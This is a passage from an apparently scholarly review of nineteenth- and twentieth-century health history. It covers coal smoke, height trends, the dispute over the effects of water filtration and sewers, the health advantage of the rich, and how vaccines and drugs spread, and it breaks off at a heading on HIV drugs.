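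Davenport's explanation of the rise in deaths is more convincing, since poor government in industrial towns cannot explain what happened in rural Devon. Szreter and Mooney have a stronger case on the later fall. In the large towns Davenport studied, deaths at ages one to four fell from an average of 192 per 1,000 in the 1860s to 164 in the 1870s. Across the country, scarlet fever's share of deaths at those ages fell only from 14.8% to 13.1%. If those shares held in the towns, scarlet fever accounts for about 7 of the 28 per 1,000 by which deaths fell. Other causes, possibly including the sewers and cleaner water of those years, must account for the rest.

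### Coal smoke

Neither side in this exchange measured the effect of smoke, the most direct way steam power could have harmed health. Beach and Hanlon (2018) tried to do so in *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy*. Nobody monitored air quality in the 1850s, so they estimated each district's industrial coal use by multiplying the number of workers in each local industry by the amount of coal that industry typically used per worker. A district with many ironworkers would have a much higher estimate than one with the same number of tailors.

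Smoky districts were also crowded and poor, so simply comparing their death rates with those of clean districts would be misleading. Beach and Hanlon therefore used wind direction. Two districts equally close to a group of ironworks may share its labour market and trade, but the one downwind gets more of its smoke. Higher death rates downwind are evidence that the smoke itself was harmful.

"Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy" found that a one-standard-deviation increase in industrial coal use raised infant mortality by about 6 to 8%, and that industrial coal explained roughly a third of the gap in death rates between town and country. The estimate assumes that each industry used about the same amount of coal per worker everywhere. It also compares places in the 1850s, so it doesn't show whether towns had become more dangerous since the 1820s. But it does identify harm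 to health from industry itself, which better drains would not have prevented.

### What height records

Death rates don't measure the health of survivors, so historians try to judge it from their height. Children grow fastest in their first few years and again in adolescence, and a shortage of food or repeated infection slows their growth. The average height of Stuttgart schoolchildren at each age fell during both world wars, when food was scarce, and rose in the years between. Harris stresses that children can catch up. A child who is ill or hungry for a short time usually returns to the earlier path of growth, while one who faces years of hardship becomes a shorter adult. Adult height is therefore a good record of long deprivation in childhood, but not of a single bad winter or a brief epidemic.

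The historians Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory found that the average height of British men born between the mid-eighteenth century and about 1825 rose slowly and unevenly. Later generations were shorter, which fits the higher death rates among small children. The economist John Komlos disputes the earlier rise. Most of the measurements come from army recruits, and the army rejected men below a minimum height, which it changed depending on how many soldiers it needed. Historians therefore have to estimate how many short men are missing from the records, and different methods give different trends. They also disagree about whether food supplies per person rose or fell.

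The average height of French and Swedish conscripts rose steadily over the century, even though more small children died in both countries around mid-century. Evidently, a rise in deaths from infection did not necessarily make the survivors shorter.

The American decline in height is better documented and more surprising. Income per person grew by 60% between 1820 and 1860, yet white men born in the 1830s and afterwards were shorter than those born before. Economic historians call this the "Antebellum Puzzle", after the period before the Civil War of 1861–65. They usually estimate that men born in 1860 were about 1.25 inches (3.2 cm) shorter than those born in the early 1830s.

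### Shorter recruits or shorter people

Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, question whether the average height of Americans fell at all. The US army consisted mainly of volunteers, and taller men tend to earn more in civilian life. When civilian pay improves, tall men have more reason to stay out of the army.

Suppose half of all men average 175 cm and the other half 169 cm, so the population averages 172 cm. If 10% of each group enlists, recruits also average 172 cm. Civilian pay then improves, mostly for the taller group, so only 4% of them enlist, while 10% of the shorter group still do. The average recruit is now 170.7 cm tall ((4 × 175 + 10 × 169) ÷ 14), 1.3 cm shorter than before, even though heights in the population have not changed.

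Historians often adjust for armies taking too many men from some regions or occupations. This does not correct for selection within those groups, as when shorter farm labourers enlist and taller ones stay at home. Bodenhorn and colleagues found signs of such selection. Fully grown men born in the same year should have the same average height whenever they enlist, but in almost all the samples the average differed with the year of enlistment.

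Weighted by sample size, 21 North American samples with more than 230,000 people in total imply that average height fell by only about 0.2 cm between the generations of 1830 and 1890. Countries such as France, Italy and the Netherlands measured nearly all young men for conscription, and their records show no large, lasting decline in height.

Komlos and A'Hearn (2019), in *Clarifications of a Puzzle*, reply that this average combines the fall in height before the Civil War with the recovery after it. Ten of the 21 samples also cover groups whose height they would not have expected to fall, such as the wealthy, who could afford more expensive food, and enslaved people, whose owners had a financial interest in feeding them. Without those samples, the average decline roughly doubles to 0.45 cm, even with the years after the war included.

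Their best evidence comes from comparing men who enlisted at the same time. They accept that men who joined the Union Army late in the war were about 2 cm shorter than those who joined at the start. But if this gap is the same for every birth year, it does not affect a comparison among men who enlisted in the same year. Among those men, height fell by an average of about half an inch per decade of birth. It also fell by 0.4 to 0.8 inches among men who enlisted within the same 90 days, too short a time for civilian pay to have changed much.

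Changes in army pay also count against the selection argument. Including enlistment bonuses, army pay rose during the war from 64% to 103% of civilian wages in cities, and from 108% to 174% in the countryside. Better pay should have attracted taller men, yet recruits became shorter. Komlos and A'Hearn think patriotism drew men from all classes at first and then faded.

Comparing men who enlisted together still leaves one possible bias, because those born earlier were also older. If the army attracted unusually tall 30-year-olds and unusually short 23-year-olds, heights would appear to fall even if they hadn't. The census suggests the opposite, since soldiers owned about 60% as much as other northern men of their age at 23, but only 45% at 30. The older recruits were therefore poorer for their age, and probably shorter, so heights may have fallen more than the records show.

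Zimran (2018), in *Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, tried to measure the bias and remove it. He traced soldiers to the census returns of their childhood and compared them with a random sample of boys of the same generations to estimate how likely a boy from a given background was to enlist. He then checked whether soldiers who had been unlikely to enlist were shorter than those who had been likely to. If prosperous craftsmen's sons enlisted only when poor health had limited their other prospects, the few in the army would be short for their background.

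For this to work, Zimran needed something that affected enlistment but not height. He used the share of a county's votes that went to Abraham Lincoln in 1860, on the grounds that political conviction made men readier to fight but did not make them grow. He also allowed family background to affect enlistment differently during and after the war, while assuming that it affected height in the same way throughout. His result for men born between 1832 and 1860 divides the recorded fall into two parts:

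fall among recruits (1.29 inches) = fall in the population (0.64) + change in selection (0.65)

About 1.6 cm, or half of the recorded decline, was therefore real. The other half appeared mainly because historians had combined two different armies into one series. Nearly half of eligible men served in the Union Army at some point, while the peacetime army that measured the younger generations took only about 2% of them, usually men with few other options. Komlos and A'Hearn cite a larger corrected fall of 0.94 inches (2.4 cm) from the published version of Zimran's study. Either figure could be somewhat wrong if the counties that favored Lincoln also had differences in diet or disease that the census does not record.

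Even if heights did fall, that is weak evidence that factories harmed health, because more than half of American workers were still farming at the end of the period. Komlos and A'Hearn cite an estimate that the supply of calories per person fell by 11% in the 1840s and the supply of protein by 18%, while food became much more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Families may therefore have bought more cloth and less meat. Growing towns and busier transport routes may also have spread disease, but the height records are not enough to separate these causes.

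### Wages, health and hours in one index

If wages rise while working hours lengthen and health does not improve, it is hard to say whether people are better off. Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong (2021), in *Optimism or pessimism?*, tried to answer this for England with an index, based on economic theory, that estimates how much well-being an average worker could expect. Longer life expectancy and higher real wages raise the index, while longer working hours and greater inequality lower it.

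Welfare by this measure was only 22% higher in 1850 than in 1760, and the improvement was about a fifth smaller than the growth in national income per person. Gallardo Albarrán (2022) finds in *Industrialization, health and human welfare* that welfare fell by about 0.3% a year between 1760 and 1800. The 5-year gain in life expectancy offset falling real wages, but not longer hours and rising inequality as well. After 1800 welfare rose by almost 0.7% a year, because wages grew while hours and inequality stopped rising. Over the whole period, working time rose from roughly 2,500 to 3,200 hours a year. Better health contributed more to the total gain than higher wages did, and nearly all of that contribution came before 1800, when most industrial towns were still small.

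Earlier composite measures, such as the Human Development Index, show improvement in both periods because they omit working hours and inequality. The new index's weak point is its wage series, in which real wages fall by almost 0.3% a year before 1800, whereas in Allen's figures they rise by 0.39%. If the index is a simple sum of its four parts, using Allen's figure would turn the early decline in welfare into a gain of about 0.4% a year. The modest gain after 1800 is a more reliable finding, since all the main wage series rise between then and 1850.

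The index also leaves out schooling, pollution and factory discipline, and it uses national life expectancy. A family that left rural Devon for Liverpool in 1840 earned higher wages, but its newborn children were nearly three times as likely to die before the age of five.

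## Clean water and sewers

Death rates in England's large towns began to fall in the 1870s, and sewers and cleaner water are among the likely causes. Economists have estimated the effect of these improvements in American cities, the towns around Boston and the neighbourhoods of Paris. The estimates differ widely, partly because of errors in the most influential study.

### How the works block infection

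Typhoid, cholera and many kinds of diarrhoea spread when germs from one person's excrement reach another person's mouth, through drinking water or on hands, flies and food. Alsan and Goldin (2019) explain in *Watersheds in Child Mortality* that sewers and clean water block different parts of this path. Sewers carry excrement away before it can reach wells, hands or flies. Filters, chlorine and protected reservoirs make water safe to drink and wash with. Sewers and clean water work better together, since dirty hands can contaminate clean tap water, and household drains need piped water to flush them.

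Early filters strained out germs by letting water trickle through sand and gravel. One in Lawrence, Massachusetts, cut the bacteria in polluted river water from 10,800 to 110 per cubic centimetre. Engineers also killed germs with chlorine, which they first added as bleaching powder. This cost very little because it took only 8 to 16 pounds per million gallons. Greater Boston used a third method, storing water in protected reservoirs, where many of the bacteria died.

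London's water companies had to filter river water from 1855, and the city's new main sewers opened in 1865. Hamburg began building modern sewers in the 1840s but did not filter its water until 1893, the year after cholera killed more than 8,000 people there. Paris greatly extended its sewers from the mid-nineteenth century, but until 1886 the law barred buildings from emptying solid waste into them. Nearly every large American city had sewers by the early 1900s. Jersey City became the first to chlorinate its water continuously in 1908, and by 1928 all 25 large American cities in one study did so. Seventeen of them had built filtration plants by 1940.

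### The dispute over American cities

In 2005 the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller published the best-known study of clean water's effects on health. They used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in death rates across 13 American cities that began to filter and chlorinate their water at different times. They estimated that filtration lowered total mortality by 15% and infant mortality by 35%, and that clean water cost about $500 per year of life saved, in 2003 dollars.

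Cutler and Miller first credited clean water with 43% of the fall in total mortality between 1900 and 1936, and 74% of the fall in infant mortality. Their undated *Erratum* lowered these shares to 41% and 59%, because they had divided a change in logarithms by a percentage change. For infants, the combined effect of filtration and chlorination was −0.46 in logarithms, which is a fall of 37%, not 46%.

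A larger challenge came from Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019; journal version 2022), in *Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*. They studied water filtration, sewage treatment plants, aqueducts from distant reservoirs, and rules for clean milk in 25 cities from 1900 to 1940. Filtration reduced typhoid deaths by 36%, about as much as Cutler and Miller had found, but it reduced infant mortality by only 11 to 12% and total mortality by a statistically insignificant 1 to 2%. They found little evidence that any of the other measures saved lives.

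Over those forty years, infant deaths in the 25 cities fell from 383 to 80 per 100,000 inhabitants, partly because birth rates fell. Anderson and colleagues calculate that the 1940 rate would have been 97 without filtration plants. Filtration therefore explains about 6% of the decline (17 of 303 deaths per 100,000).

They also reran the 2005 study, making one correction at a time. The table gives the estimated fall in mortality from filtration, and each row includes the corrections from the rows above it.

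| Version of the estimate | All deaths | Infant deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cutler and Miller's original, 13 cities | 15% | 35% |
| Without five faulty observations for Memphis | 12% | 31% |
| With consistent population figures (all deaths) or corrected death counts (infants) | 8% | 12% |
| With revised starting dates | 4% | 4% |
| With Anderson and colleagues' statistical method | 4% | 9% |
| The same method, 25 cities, 1900–1940 | 1–2% | 11–12% |

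The largest change to the infant results came from correcting 79 of the 410 death counts. Cutler and Miller (2020), in their *Comment* on the re-examination, accept these corrections and explain how most of the errors arose. For nine cities in 1910–17, they had separate figures for white and non-white residents. They multiplied each group's number of deaths by its share of the population and added the results, which works only for death rates. If 500 infants die in each of two groups that make up 60% and 40% of a city, this method gives 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 500 = 500 deaths instead of 1,000.

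Cutler and Miller now also estimate that filtration reduced infant mortality by about 12%, but they still credit clean water with 38% of the fall in total mortality. Anderson, Charles and Rees put the share at 8 to 14% in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2019), a reply to an earlier version of the comment. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to count a city's population and how to date the start of filtration.

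Calculating a city's death rate requires an estimate of its population that year. For 1910–17, Cutler and Miller used rates published at the time, when the Census Bureau estimated populations by assuming that cities were still growing as they had between 1900 and 1910. Anderson and colleagues interpolated between the 1910 and 1920 censuses. For fast-growing Detroit in 1917, the Bureau's method gives a population of just over 600,000 and a death rate of 1,894 per 100,000, while interpolation gives more than 800,000 people and a rate of 1,405. Cutler and Miller themselves calculate that switching to interpolation reduces the estimated effect of filtration on total mortality from 12% to 8%. Interpolation is more convincing because it uses the 1920 count, which officials did not yet have.

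The starting dates are harder to settle. Philadelphia opened its filtration plants in stages between 1902 and 1909, and researchers have used 1906, 1908 and 1909 as its first year. Anderson and colleagues often count the first year in part, giving a plant that opened in September a value of about 0.3 for that year, while Cutler and Miller give it a full 1. With Anderson and colleagues' dates and Cutler and Miller's population figures, filtration lowers total mortality by 9% if the first year counts in part and by 14% if it counts in full. Ideally, researchers would know what share of residents received filtered water each month. An estimate that changes this much with how one year is counted is fragile, and 13 cities are probably too few for a precise one.

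The causes of death are another reason to doubt that clean water had a very large effect on total mortality. Typhoid caused only 39 of the 1,840 deaths per 100,000 people in large cities in 1900. In Cutler and Miller's corrected figures, clean water explains about 5% of the fall in total mortality through its effect on waterborne diseases, and about 20% through its effect on pneumonia, tuberculosis, meningitis and diphtheria. Intestinal infections may have left people too weak to survive these other diseases. But Alsan and Goldin found that water and sewers around Boston had no effect on deaths from tuberculosis, or on deaths among older children and adults.

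Filtration is still a worthwhile investment under the smaller estimates. If the true effect on total mortality was half the original estimate, the cost per year of life saved doubles to about $1,000.

### Water and sewers together around Boston

The Boston project began with complaints from wealthy residents about the smell of sewage, much of which came down the rivers from neighbouring towns. In 1887 the state legislature told the State Board of Health to plan a joint sewer system, and the law forced these towns to join and pay for it. A joint water system began delivering reservoir water in 1898. Engineers based the order of construction mainly on terrain and distance from the harbour, and quicksand and boulders caused delays. The timing therefore had little to do with how healthy a town already was, which makes comparisons between towns more reliable.

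Alsan and Goldin compared 60 towns and cities in Massachusetts, excluding Boston itself, from 1880 to 1920. In simplified form, their model is:

log death rate = a × water + b × sewers + c × (water × sewers) + other factors

Clean water and sewers each had a small effect on their own, but together they lowered mortality among children under five by 23% and among infants by 20%. This explains about a third of the fall in child mortality and 48% of the fall in infant mortality in the towns that received both. The estimates allow the combined effect to differ from the sum of the two separate effects.

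A simpler comparison gives nearly the same answer. Child mortality fell by 55% in towns that received both systems and by 41% in towns that received neither. If both groups had started with 100 deaths, they would have ended with 45 and 59, a difference of 23%. The true benefit may be larger, because towns outside the joint systems were also trying to improve their water.

These findings conflict less with those of Anderson and colleagues than they appear to. Most of the large cities in the American dispute had sewers before 1900, so that research cannot measure the effects those sewers had already had. Anderson and colleagues studied sewage treatment plants, which cleaned waste before it entered a river or lake and so would often have helped towns downstream more than the city that paid for them.

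### Rich and poor districts of Paris

In Paris, sewers often ran past poor people's homes for years before their buildings connected to them. *Sewers' diffusion and the decline of mortality* (Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal, 2016) followed 80 neighbourhoods from 1880 to 1913. In the early 1880s, life expectancy at age one was about seven years below the city average in the worst eight neighbourhoods and about 13 years above the rest of the city in the best eight. Rents averaged 3,200 francs a year around the Champs-Élysées and 179 francs in Charonne, on the eastern edge.

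Clean water reached poor Parisians fairly early. By 1885 two-thirds of buildings had a connection to the city supply, and people in the rest could use free neighbourhood taps. Sewer connections spread much more slowly. In 1886 the city first allowed landlords to connect their buildings' waste pipes directly to the sewers. By 1895 it had laid 85% of the sewer lines it would have in 1913, but only 10% of buildings had a direct connection. The share reached about half in 1904 and 68% in 1913. Residents of the other buildings relied on pits or tanks that workers had to empty, and piped water increased the amount of dirty water to remove.

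To connect a building to the sewer, landlords had to convert it and pay 60 francs a year for each connected pipe, or 30 francs if the building rented for less than 500 francs. Suppose a building has ten flats and one waste pipe, and tenants will pay 1% more rent for a sewer connection. At average Champs-Élysées rents, the landlord collects an extra 320 francs a year and pays 60. At average Charonne rents, he collects only 18 francs more, so he loses money even before paying for the building work. The Charonne tenants may want the sewer just as much, but the extra rent they can offer doesn't cover the landlord's costs.

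The city made sewer connection compulsory in 1894, but landlords fought the rule in court and officials enforced it mainly on new buildings. A tax on all property could have paid for quick connection everywhere, but the rich would have had to subsidise the many poor tenants. So the sewers at first increased inequality between neighbourhoods.

Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal estimate that connecting another 28% of a neighbourhood's buildings to the sewers raised life expectancy at age one by 1.0 to 1.3 years, after allowing for lasting differences between neighbourhoods and citywide changes. At that rate, going from no connections to 68% added roughly 2.4 to 3.2 years. Because many Parisian families sent newborns to wet nurses outside the city, the estimate leaves out infants, who probably gained most. Its main weakness is that connections rose steadily almost everywhere, so another steadily growing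 influence could account for part of the effect. When Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal allow each neighbourhood its own trend, the effect stays about the same size but is no longer statistically significant.

### Black and white Americans on the same pipes

A city that adds chlorine at the waterworks treats the water in every tap without needing landlords to agree. Poor people benefit if the pipes reach them. The economic historian Werner Troesken argued that in American cities around 1900 they often did, despite severe racial discrimination. According to NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, a research summary by Anderson, Charles and Rees, he reasoned that Black and white residents lived "almost side by side", so it was costly to deny Black households clean water. White residents also feared that disease would spread from their Black neighbours. By the same logic, segregation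 makes exclusion cheaper, because a city can leave out a whole district by stopping the pipes at its edge.

Later work by the three economists and Tianyi Wang, covering 1906 to 1938, supports part of this account. Chlorination reduced Black infant mortality by 9% but had no observable effect on white infant mortality. Among Black children under two, deaths from diarrhoeal disease fell by 17%. Filtration helped both groups equally. Black families may have been less able to boil or disinfect their water before the city treated it, and their children were more often malnourished and so more vulnerable to infection.

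Chlorinating city water can help only the people who drink it, so the result is evidence that many Black families had access to city water, though not that they got it as early as white families did. The result may also explain why Anderson and colleagues found no benefit from chlorination across their 25 cities, since a gain among a minority of infants can easily be too small to detect in the average for all infants.

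### Higher incomes or public health

In the 1960s and 1970s the British physician Thomas McKeown argued that rising living standards, above all better food, had caused most of the long fall in mortality. He reasoned largely by elimination. Deaths from tuberculosis, for example, had fallen steeply before doctors could cure it, so medicine could not be the main cause. McKeown gave sanitation a smaller role, chiefly in reducing cholera and typhoid. The economist Robert Fogel also emphasised nutrition. The historian Simon Szreter objected that McKeown had given public health too little credit. Szreter blamed local politics for the high death rates in English towns.

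By the 2000s many economists favoured public health as the explanation for falling mortality, partly because of Cutler and Miller's original results. In a 2015 review, the economist Dora Costa called filtration and chlorination perhaps the biggest contributor to the decline in infant mortality, and cited the 74% figure. The corrected figures do not support that claim for American cities after 1900.

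But they do not establish McKeown's explanation either. When Anderson and colleagues allowed for manufacturing wages, the effect of filtration on infant mortality hardly changed, so higher pay does not explain that effect. They suggest better food, better housing and refrigeration as possible causes of the rest of the decline, but call these "educated guesses". The evidence on tuberculosis supports McKeown more. American deaths from the disease fell from 194 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 71 in 1930, and early public health campaigns against it contributed little, according to the NBER summary. In Paris, both explanations have some support. Kesztenbaum's *Income versus Sanitation*, an earlier version of the Paris study, found that a one-standard-deviation rise in either income or sewer connections added about two years to life expectancy.

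The two explanations also overlap, because water and sewer pipes cost money. German cities with higher incomes built waterworks earlier, and Parisian landlords with richer tenants connected first. A labourer in Charonne whose wages rose could buy more food, as McKeown's account requires, but could get a sewer connection only if his landlord agreed to install one.

### Safe water today

The World Health Organization and UNICEF estimate that 2.1 billion people, about one in four, lacked safely managed drinking water in 2024, and that 3.4 billion lacked safely managed sanitation. Safely managed drinking water is available at home when needed and free from contamination.

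Cheap water treatment can still save children's lives. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of a Mexican programme that raised the share of people receiving chlorinated water by 30 percentage points and substantially reduced children's deaths from diarrhoea. But Alsan and Goldin conclude from the Boston evidence that building water or sewer systems piecemeal is unlikely to improve child health much. Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal also note that poor households in developing countries often go without a connection when the fees are high.

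## Vaccines and medicines

Several economists have argued that new medical knowledge at first widens the gap in health between rich and poor, because people who need a new medicine usually have to hear about it, find a supplier and pay for it, all of which is easier for the rich.

### The British aristocracy pulls ahead

*What does the empirical evidence tell us about the injustice of health inequalities?* (Deaton, 2011) compares the lifespans of British ducal families with those of the general population of England. Until 1750 the ducal families lived no longer than other people, and sometimes died younger, although they presumably ate better. By 1850–74 they lived about 20 years longer than the general population. Deaton thinks that before 1750 money could buy no effective protection against disease. Afterwards the rich could pay for new methods such as cinchona bark, which treats malaria,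 and variolation, which produced immunity to smallpox by giving a healthy person matter from a patient's scabs.

*The Determinants of Mortality* (Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney, 2006) describes later examples. Doctors' babies died as often as other people's until doctors understood that germs cause disease. After researchers established that smoking kills, better-educated Americans quit faster. The difference in smoking rates between high-school and college graduates grew from about 9 to 15.5 percentage points between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s. The paper suggests that the health gradient becomes steeper when useful medical knowledge arrives faster.

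The size of the aristocrats' lead is uncertain. *Medics, Monarchs and Mortality, 1600-1800* (Johansson 2010) cites an estimate of only 8 years for 1838–54. Part of the difference may come from the method. Genealogists follow each generation of aristocrats until they die, so the figure for those born in 1850–74 includes the benefits of medicine and hygiene well into the twentieth century. National life expectancy usually reflects the death rates of a single period, so comparing the two exaggerates the aristocrats' lead when death rates are falling.

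Johansson found an even sharper change in the royal family. Life expectancy doubled from 24.7 years for royals born in the 1600s to 49.4 for those born in the 1700s. Royals went from living about ten years less than ordinary English people to living over ten years more, though the family was small enough for a few early deaths to change its average considerably. Johansson attributes the gain mainly to better survival among adults, as court physicians learned to prevent or treat severe dysentery, syphilis, malaria, scurvy and smallpox. No more than 2% of Europeans could afford such care.

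Kendall, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Health inequality in Britain before 1750*, question the view that the rich had no health advantage before 1750. Dukes' children in that period were more likely than other children to die before the age of five, but generally less likely to die between five and fourteen. Life expectancy at birth hid the older children's advantage because it depends heavily on deaths in early childhood.

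Kendall and colleagues blame wet nursing for many of the early deaths. Breastfeeding suppresses fertility, so aristocratic mothers who gave their babies to wet nurses could become pregnant every year, and children born so close together are less likely to survive. Around the middle of the century the physician William Cadogan helped make it fashionable for wealthy mothers to breastfeed, as poor mothers had always done. Deaths among small ducal children fell sharply, and on this account the switch to breastfeeding allowed the rich to catch up.

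Kendall and colleagues also point out that death rates between the ages of five and fourteen hardly changed after 1750, although new medicines should have helped older children too. This is a weaker argument against variolation, because where smallpox was always present, it mostly killed young children. In Sweden around 1790, only about 5% of smallpox victims were ten or older. So variolation could explain some of the fall in deaths before age five.

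Changes in infant feeding also cannot easily explain why older aristocrats lived longer. According to *Estimates of Life Expectancy in Various High Mortality Populations*, a compilation of historical data, a fifty-year-old man from the peerage could expect to live another 14.4 years if born in 1600–24 and another 18.3 if born in 1725–49. The health gradient is probably older than Deaton supposed, but it seems to have become much steeper in the eighteenth century, with medicine as one of several causes.

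### A cheap vaccine in Sweden

Smallpox vaccination soon reached far beyond the rich. In 1796 the English physician Edward Jenner showed that cowpox, a mild infection, protected people against smallpox. Vaccination was safer than variolation and very cheap, because a vaccinator could take matter from one child's arm to vaccinate the next. It reached Sweden at the end of 1801, where parish clerks as well as doctors vaccinated people, and the state made it compulsory in 1816.

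Ager, Hansen and Jensen (2018), in *Fertility and Early-Life Mortality*, measured the effect of vaccination on infant mortality by comparing places where smallpox had been common with places where it had been rarer. Suppose smallpox kills 40 of every 1,000 infants in one county and 10 in another, and vaccination prevents nine-tenths of these deaths. Infant mortality should then fall by 36 per 1,000 in the first county and 9 in the second. An improvement that helped both counties equally, such as a run of good harvests, could not explain the difference of 27. The researchers found that infant mortality fell more in parishes whose counties had suffered more from smallpox.

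They did not compare rich and poor families. But the rich were too few to have much effect on the death rates of ordinary parishes, so many poorer families must have benefited. Vaccination was unusually easy to spread because it was cheap and needed no hospital or long course of treatment.

### Sulfa drugs

For more than a century after Jenner, doctors could do little to cure infections. Sulfa drugs, introduced in the 1930s, were the first effective treatment for several common bacterial diseases. *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* (Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith, 2010) estimates how many American deaths the drugs prevented after they became widely available in 1937.

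Death rates were already falling, so Jayachandran and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare diseases that sulfa drugs could treat with diseases they could not, such as tuberculosis. If deaths from a treatable disease fall by 40% while deaths from an untreatable one fall by 15%, the estimated effect of the drug is a 29% reduction in deaths (1 − 0.60 ÷ 0.85).

By this method, sulfa drugs reduced maternal deaths by 24 to 36%, pneumonia deaths by 17 to 32%, and scarlet fever deaths by 52 to 65% between 1937 and 1943. They lowered total mortality by 2 to 3% and added 0.4 to 0.7 years to life expectancy. American life expectancy rose by 31 years over the twentieth century, or about 1.9 years in an average six-year period. The gain from sulfa drugs was therefore between a fifth and two-fifths of the average six-year gain.

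White Americans benefited more from the pills than Black Americans did. The pills were simple to take, but patients generally needed a doctor to diagnose the infection and prescribe them, and Black Americans had much less access to doctors and hospitals. Chlorinated city water, which didn't require seeing a doctor, had helped Black infants more than white infants.

The drugs also affected the later lives of people who were small children when the drugs arrived. Bhalotra, Clarke and Venkataramani, in *The Long Run Economic Effects of Medical Innovation*, used census data to estimate these effects. With less pneumonia in early childhood, people on average got more education, were more likely to have a job, earned more and had fewer disabilities that limited their work. Better health also changed whether and when women married and had children, which reduced their gains at work.

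Black Americans born in the most discriminatory states gained much less than those born elsewhere, even though the drugs had reduced disease more in the most discriminatory states. Bhalotra and colleagues measured discrimination by the share of a state's population enslaved in 1860 and by the number of its Jim Crow laws, which enforced segregation.

*Malaria, race and inequality* found a similar result for the campaign to eradicate malaria in the American South in the early twentieth century. White people born in malarial areas close to the start of the campaign got more schooling and earned more than those born earlier. Schooling among Black people did not change significantly, so the gap between the two groups widened. Children benefit less from better health when they have no good school to attend.

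### How gaps can widen and then close

The epidemiologist Cesar Victora and his colleagues proposed the *inverse equity hypothesis* as a general explanation of such gaps. They suggested that the wealthy adopt a new health measure first, so inequality grows. As more people receive it, the other groups catch up, the poorest last. The invented figures below show the percentage of each fifth of the population that receives a new treatment.

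| Stage | Richest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Poorest fifth | Average | Gap between richest and poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 16 | 48 points |
| Middle | 95 | 75 | 55 | 40 | 20 | 57 | 75 points |
| Late | 99 | 97 | 95 | 92 | 67 | 90 | 32 points |
| Nearly complete | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 98 | 3 points |

The gap between richest and poorest in percentage points grows and then shrinks, while the ratio between them falls throughout, from 25 to 1 at the early stage to about 5 to 1 at the middle stage. Two researchers using the same data could therefore disagree about whether inequality had risen. In the early stage the richest fifth is far ahead of everyone else, which researchers call "top inequality". In the late stage the poorest fifth is far behind everyone else, which they call "bottom inequality".

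Victora, Joseph and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *The inverse equity hypothesis*, using data on the share of births in health facilities from 286 surveys in 89 low- and middle-income countries between 1993 and 2015. They built an index that distinguishes top from bottom inequality. The results broadly supported the hypothesis. Top inequality occurred mostly in countries where few women gave birth in a facility, and bottom inequality in countries where most did.

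*Analyses of inequalities in RMNCH*, a review of research on the health of mothers and children, cites other surveys that found top inequality in Bangladesh, Burundi and Timor-Leste, and bottom inequality in Colombia. In the Dominican Republic, nearly all births took place in a health facility and the gap between rich and poor was small. The review also shows that comparing broad groups can hide part of the gap. In 46 surveys, the share of births attended by skilled staff differed by 45 percentage points between the richest and poorest fifths, but by 53 points between the richest and poorest tenths.

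In Bangladesh in 2017–18, 79% of the richest fifth of women gave birth in a health facility, compared with 26% of the poorest fifth, according to *Socioeconomic inequalities in utilizing facility delivery in Bangladesh*. In Nepal in 2019, about 95% of the richest fifth and just under 60% of the poorest fifth did so, according to *Predictors of wealth-related inequality in institutional delivery*. More women used these services in Nepal and the gap was smaller, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But this comparison is weaker evidence than following one country over time, because Nepal and Bangladesh may differ in other ways.

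The hypothesis also does not mean that gaps close by themselves. In Sweden, parishes organised vaccination and the state required it, but in many countries nobody has done as much to provide maternity care. Equal access to one treatment does not remove the health gradient either, because new treatments keep arriving and illness has many other causes. In Britain, class differences in health persisted after the National Health Service introduced free care in 1948. In 1997–2001, professional men in England and Wales could expect to live 8.4 years longer than male manual workers, and the gap had grown since the early 1970s.

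Some of the gradient also arises because poor health can lower income. Cutler and colleagues stress that sick people often lose their jobs or retire early. Smoking and other known risks account for only part of the rest. In a study of British civil servants, the death rate in the lowest ranks was 2.7 times that in the highest, and still just over twice as high after researchers adjusted for these risks.

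Deaton considers inequalities that come from medical innovation among the most benign. In the table's early stage, the poorest fifth are no less healthy than before the treatment existed, and they may eventually receive it. This is a good reason not to hold back new medicines, but it does not help people who die before the treatment reaches them.

### Vaccination in poor countries

After the Second World War, governments and international agencies introduced antibiotics, vaccines and insecticides to poor countries together, within a few years. Rich countries had taken generations to develop them. Life expectancy rose by nearly 30 years in India and China between 1950 and the early 2000s. In Africa it rose by more than 13 years between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, before AIDS reversed some of the gain.

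Higher incomes explain only part of this improvement. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated that they accounted for about 15% of the increase in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. In 2000, China's income per person was roughly that of the United States in the 1880s, but its life expectancy was about 72 years, the same as that of the United States in 1970.

An international vaccination campaign ended smallpox in 1977. In 1974, when fewer than 5% of the world's infants received routine vaccines, the World Health Organization started a programme to bring childhood vaccination to every country. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock et al., 2024) estimates that vaccines saved 154 million lives over the next fifty years, including those of 146 million children under five. It attributes 40% of the worldwide fall in infant mortality to vaccination.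 These estimates are less certain than they look because they depend on assumptions about how many children would have died without vaccines.

Measles vaccination accounts for about 60% of the lives saved. It prevented comparatively few deaths in the United States, because better-fed children with access to medical care seldom died of measles. Just before the vaccine arrived in 1964, as many as half a million Americans a year caught the disease, but it directly caused fewer than 1,000 deaths. Cutler and colleagues calculate that the decline of diseases that now have vaccines, excluding tuberculosis, explains only 3% of the fall in American mortality. The measles vaccine reached poor children later than rich ones but helped them far more.

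In 2024, 85% of the world's infants received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, according to the World Health Organization and UNICEF. About 14 million received no dose. Many live in war zones or remote areas, so reaching them costs more per child than reaching the first 85% did.

### Drugs against HIV

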